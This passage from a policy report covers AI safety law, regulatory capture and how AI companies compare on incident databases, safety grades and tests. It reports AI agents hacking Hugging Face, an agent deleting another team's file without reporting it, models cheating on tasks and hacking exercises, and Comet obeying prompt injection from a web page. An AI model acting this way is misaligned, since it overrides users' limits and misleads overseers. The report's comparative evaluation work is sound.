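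The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment, but the accord itself imposes no fines.

California law might give the pledge some force anyway. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. If a company announced that an independent auditor was checking its controls when it had no such auditor, the state could seek a penalty for the false statement.

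The accord is on a faster schedule than Illinois, where the first audits are due in 2028. Its audits also differ slightly, because auditors are supposed to assess whether the controls work, not only whether a company followed its own framework. But Illinois has rules about access, conflicts of interest and publication, which matter when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple are also missing from the accord, although all three distribute AI to huge numbers of people. A pledge about training frontier models covers little of what a company does if its main role is distribution.

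### Supervising a supplier because others depend on it

New York put its Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers, in charge of its AI law. Financial regulators already have a method for dealing with dependence on a few technology companies. They decide which suppliers to supervise by looking at who relies on them, so revenue isn't the deciding factor.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. Three EU financial authorities use these registers to identify critical suppliers. They consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how many important firms use it for essential work, and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including the cloud businesses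 of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

One authority then leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If the supplier obstructs it, it can charge the supplier up to 1 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend its service.

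The UK Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then investigate the company and require it to test its resilience and report incidents. Their rules took effect in January 2025 but apply only to designated companies.

A similar regime for AI could designate a model provider because thousands of hospitals, schools or toy makers rely on it. It would also fill part of the gap in the warehouse example. DORA requires banks to report their own major technology incidents, so regulators can learn of a supplier's fault from its customers. The American AI laws don't require deployers to report such incidents.

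Regulators designed the method to keep financial services running, but a model can be always available and still give dangerous answers. Registers of contracts would also omit many open-weight models. Airbnb, for example, had no commercial agreement with Alibaba to record.

### Why the line is so high

The first argument for covering only the largest developers is that regulators have limited capacity. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul announced the hire in September 2026, about three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general added a separate enforcement unit in November. A small office can closely read the frameworks of half a dozen companies, but not those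 of more than 1,500 makers of AI toys.

Inspecting a few developers can also protect many people, since finding a fault in a shared model helps the users of every app built on it. The harms these laws define as catastrophic are most likely to come first from the most capable models, which only a few companies can afford to train. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

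They also admitted that smaller companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From 2027, a state department will review the definitions every year. The reviews may come too late, because an open-weight model from Zhipu was already building complete cyberattack tools in September 2026. Revenue also doesn't reliably show what a model can do.

Critics also say that SB 53 ignores disinformation and discrimination, and that governments can keep using AI to score people for benefits or fraud without being covered by the law (CalMatters, 2025). A lower revenue threshold would not address these complaints, because they concern the kinds of harm the law covers. It also would not reach an undressing app with $50,000 in lifetime revenue.

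Rules for particular products can cover small companies more easily. California's companion-chatbot law, its ban on certain AI toys, and the EU's ban on undressing tools apply to companies of any size, although the EU caps fines for small ones. Covering only the largest developers makes sense for laws about catastrophes if other laws deal with everyday harm. The weakness of this arrangement is enforcement, because a small foreign seller can ignore a product rule as easily as any other rule.

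### Relying on what companies disclose

These laws depend heavily on information from the companies they regulate. A developer writes its own framework, assesses its own risks, decides whether an event meets the definition, and can redact what it publishes. It also can't report an event it hasn't noticed. OpenAI says it learned about the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, so even if a law had covered the attack, the reporting period would have started late.

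Demanding more information afterwards can be slow. California's attorney general has accused OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The states could at least pool what they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sending confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help states with few experts of their own, but it would only circulate the companies' accounts more widely.

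A more direct answer is to put outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026, along with compulsory risk assessments and giving the government power to block risky training. Evaluators who could watch tests and read the raw records would not have to wait for a report. In July, they might have spotted the agents' behaviour before Hugging Face did. But California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in its own systems, so evaluators would need the time and skill to interpret the records as well as access to them.

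### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator or its rules that they serve the industry instead of the public. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made this charge against Amodei's plan. The worry is that established companies will support expensive rules because they can afford to comply and new competitors can't.

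Some evidence supports the suspicion. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law. Under the accord, the six signatories also meet regularly to set AI safety standards, so they could choose standards they already satisfy.

The thresholds are the best argument against the simplest form of the charge. A startup with $20 million in revenue pays nothing towards New York's office and needs no auditor in Illinois, while the companies that supported the Illinois law have to pay for both. If anything, the exemption helps entrants by sparing them scrutiny, as in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model. The charge would be stronger if lawmakers lowered the threshold without reducing the cost of complying.

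Capture can also make rules too weak. A company might support a modest law to head off a stricter one, or hire an auditor who wants to be rehired next year. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but auditors still have a reason to be lenient because the developer can choose someone else next time. If auditors needed a government licence, as in the federal draft, they would risk losing it by being lenient.

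Evaluators inside companies could also be captured, since they would see the same colleagues every day and might hope to work for the developer later. If the government employed them, they wouldn't depend on the developer for their pay, but they would answer to officials who may want to favour one company or punish another. Anthropic's chief executive proposed the evaluators even though the Fable 5 order gives the company particular reason to worry about such officials.

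## Comparing companies: incident databases, safety ratings and test results

The cases so far all drew a lawsuit, a regulator's attention or heavy press coverage, and a different selection might support a different conclusion. Incident databases, safety ratings and standardised tests cover many more companies. OpenAI and Anthropic usually do better in them than the incumbents or the younger companies. But the incumbents' results differ so much that the category predicts little. Hardly any of this evidence covers small deployers.

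### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, most of them news articles. Its editors group reports about the same event into one incident and record who allegedly developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automates more of this work. Its software scans news from around the world, picks out articles about harm from AI and groups them by event.

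Incident databases depend on what journalists choose to cover, so they overrepresent famous companies. Newspapers report mistakes by ChatGPT because millions of their readers use it, but they are unlikely to report the same mistake by a revision app with 5,000 users.

A fair count has to correct for both use and publicity:

incidents per user = recorded incidents / (users × chance that an incident is recorded).

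Suppose a platform has a billion users and 200 recorded incidents, and a small app has a million users and two recorded incidents. The platform has 100 times as many incidents, but only 0.2 per million users, compared with the app's 2. If the database records half of the platform's incidents but only one in 20 of the app's, the true rates are 0.4 per million users for the platform and 40 for the app.

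The chance that an incident is recorded is the hardest part to estimate. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals, and they solve it by catching two samples and checking how many animals appear in both. If a separate list of users' complaints contained 60 incidents at small companies, and a news-based database contained three of those, the database would be recording about 5 per cent of small companies' incidents. The true figure would probably be lower, because the incidents that make users complain loudly are also the ones journalists hear about.

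Counts by company also depend on whether an incident is attributed to the deployer or the developer of the model. FoloToy's bear ran on OpenAI's model, so its failure could be counted against either the small toy maker or OpenAI. Counting by developer makes the large model providers look responsible for all their customers' failures.

Complaints posted by users don't depend on journalists. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from GitHub, Hacker News and the forum LessWrong. A language model sorted them by type and severity, rating 79 per cent as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The compilers warn that the reports are unverified. Programmers use these sites far more than parents or patients do, so a deleted file is more likely to be reported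 there than bad advice to a child.

### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

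| Company | Type | Overall grade | Current harms | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New large AI developer | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | New large AI developer | C (2.28) | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Incumbent platform | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | Incumbent platform | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Entrant | D- (0.88) | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Incumbent platform | D- (0.87) | C- | D- |
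| xAI | Entrant tied to an older network | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Entrant | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Mistral | Entrant | F (0.33) | F | F |

The two new large AI developers have an average rating of 2.47, the three incumbents 1.40 and the four others 0.58. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of company type from other factors. Alibaba, an incumbent, and Z.ai, a much younger company, have almost the same rating, and the institute attributes both ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment. Country may matter more than company type in their case. The entrants all train their own models, so they are not small deployers.

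The grades also partly measure willingness to take part. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, are also the top five. Answering earned credit under one indicator and gave the experts more evidence. Another indicator, whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, reflects the company's views more than the safety of its chatbot.

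The "current harms" grades come closest to measuring the safety of products in use, although they also cover military work and watermarking. Meta's grade is lower than Z.ai's or Alibaba's. The grades rest on evidence from before Meta's Muse agent and the July attack on Hugging Face.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted the reviewers' finding that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Two are startups (Anthropic and OpenAI) and two are incumbents (Google DeepMind and Meta). The reviewers also objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

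eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions business customers that the scores don't certify how a model performs in production. A company can have an excellent whistleblowing policy and still release a bad image generator.

### What the makers of AI agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of companies. It records what the developers of 30 AI agents had made public by the end of 2025. The researchers did not test the agents. Eight of the 45 pieces of information they looked for concerned safety, such as whether the developer had published test results or let outsiders test the agent. Across all 30 agents, they found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56 per cent.

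OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft reported the most information. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight points, while agents from Moonshot and Manus, two younger companies, had information on one. This fits the idea that companies with more to lose are more careful, or at least document what they do more carefully.

However, established companies did not always disclose much. Agents for business workflows lacked 66 per cent of the safety information, compared with 60 per cent for agents that control a web browser and 44 per cent for chat-based ones. Some of the business agents came from startups and others from IBM, Salesforce and ServiceNow. The makers of business agents mostly treated safety as a matter of data security and legal compliance. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, said a security firm had tried to break into its agent platform, but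 did not disclose the method or results.

Whether a company trains its own model seems to matter more for safety practice than the company's age. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. OpenAI made two of those four agents, and Anthropic and Google made one each. These companies control both the model and the product, so they can test the two together. HubSpot runs its platform on OpenAI's models and leaves customers to decide which actions need a person's approval, so no single company sees the whole system.

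Even a well-known startup may disclose little about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Perplexity's Comet browser, even though it carries out tasks without letting the user step in. Security researchers had shown in 2025 that Comet could be made to follow commands in the text of a malicious web page.

A company may run tests without disclosing them, and disclosing them doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, including Claude Code, though popular agents get more scrutiny.

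The index mostly leaves out small companies. An agent could qualify only if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several industry safety groups, or if the agent itself had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 "stars" from GitHub users. The maker of a talking bear would rarely meet these criteria, and the index also excluded single-purpose products like the bear.

### How often models cheat

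The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker measures how models behave instead of reviewing paperwork. One of its tests puts 20 models through 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which the agent cheats on an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

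| Model | Company and type | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, new large AI developer | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, new large AI developer | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google, incumbent platform | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, new large AI developer | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google, incumbent platform | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI, entrant tied to an older network | 50.9% |
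| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google, incumbent platform | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. But the 54.8-point gap between Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is larger than the gap between the best OpenAI model and Grok. Google's money, reputation and lawyers were behind both models, so they can't explain the difference. Anthropic's models vary too, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon. A small company that rents an older or cheaper model may therefore get much riskier behaviour than one that rents the newest model from the same supplier.

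The small differences near the top are less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, and Faisal reports a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for it. Chance could therefore explain part of Anthropic's lead over Gemini 4 Neon, but not a gap of 50 points.

The order changes when Gray Swan tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the chance that a model fails at least once in 15 different attacks. Two Gemini 4 models did best, at 2.3 and 2.5 per cent. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 per cent, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7 per cent. Nvidia is one of the world's richest companies and Moonshot is a much younger one, but both models are open-weight.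 In this test, how a company releases its model seems to be a better guide to the result than the company's size.

An earlier British test also put OpenAI and Anthropic in the opposite order. The UK's AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on hacking exercises and counted any step that broke the rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 per cent. The difference between 11.4 and 9.1 per cent could be chance. This test used older models and different tasks, so its results don't contradict the later ones, but a single test is a poor basis for calling a company safe.

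Both organisations tested models rather than the products people use. A deployer can limit what an agent may delete or make it ask permission, but can also remove a protection that the model provider recommends. The talking toys from Curio and FoloToy, for example, behaved very differently although both seemed to use OpenAI's technology. Gray Swan's scores are most useful to a company choosing a model, and are little help in judging what that company does with it afterwards.

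Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, some of whom may be unhappy with their scores.

### Research on products after release

Companies could fill some of these gaps by publishing research on their own products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability written between January 2020 and March 2025 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Only 4 per cent of the corporate papers and 6 per cent of the university papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medical and financial uses, persuasion, misinformation and hallucinations.

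Safety research made up between 15 and 18 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers, depending on whether the published totals include the safety papers, compared with 12 or 13 per cent at the universities. But corporate work was increasingly about training and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives are part of the reason, since a company that studies its product's harms may produce evidence for a lawsuit. Universities have less to fear, but they can't see the companies' records of how people use the products.

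Small deployers are again the least studied. Strauss and colleagues say almost nobody had published research on how well companies that rent a model add their own safeguards. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying conversations without exposing individual users, covered people using Anthropic's app but not the customers of businesses that rented Claude.

The 4 per cent figure has limits. The researchers used a language model to help classify the papers and found high-stakes subjects by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they could have missed relevant work. Companies also keep some research private. The sample ends just before OpenAI published its account of the sycophantic ChatGPT update and Anthropic published its account of the three Claude bugs, both of which examined products in use. Staufer and colleagues' newer evidence suggests such openness was still rare at the end of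 2025, when the developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no internal safety results.

### What a fair comparison would need

To compare incumbents, new large AI developers and entrants, researchers would have to start with incidents per user, or per hour of use for harms such as emotional dependence. They would also have to measure use in the same way for every company. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving independent researchers structured access to records from deployed systems, which would help them check both usage and incident counts.

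The incidents also need a common severity scale. Otherwise a company with 30 harmless formatting errors looks worse than one whose chatbot contributed to a death. The four levels used for the agent complaints would be a reasonable start if people checked the serious cases without knowing which company was involved. Emotional harm would need its own definitions, because "recoverable loss" makes more sense for a deleted file than for a teenager's dependence on a chatbot. The reporting laws for large developers don't provide a common scale, since they leave out most everyday harm.

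The sample has to include small deployers, and researchers can't choose companies based on who has been in the news. They could draw apps and toys at random from store listings and test each with the same long conversations. Even if they tested products from 100 of China's roughly 1,500 AI toy makers and found no serious fault, about 3 per cent of the makers, or 45 companies, could still be selling a toy with one.

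The same researchers could compare products that run on the same model, one from a large company and several from small ones. If the small companies' products did worse, the model could not be the reason. The researchers could then report the faults, repeat the tests, and record how many days each company took to fix them.
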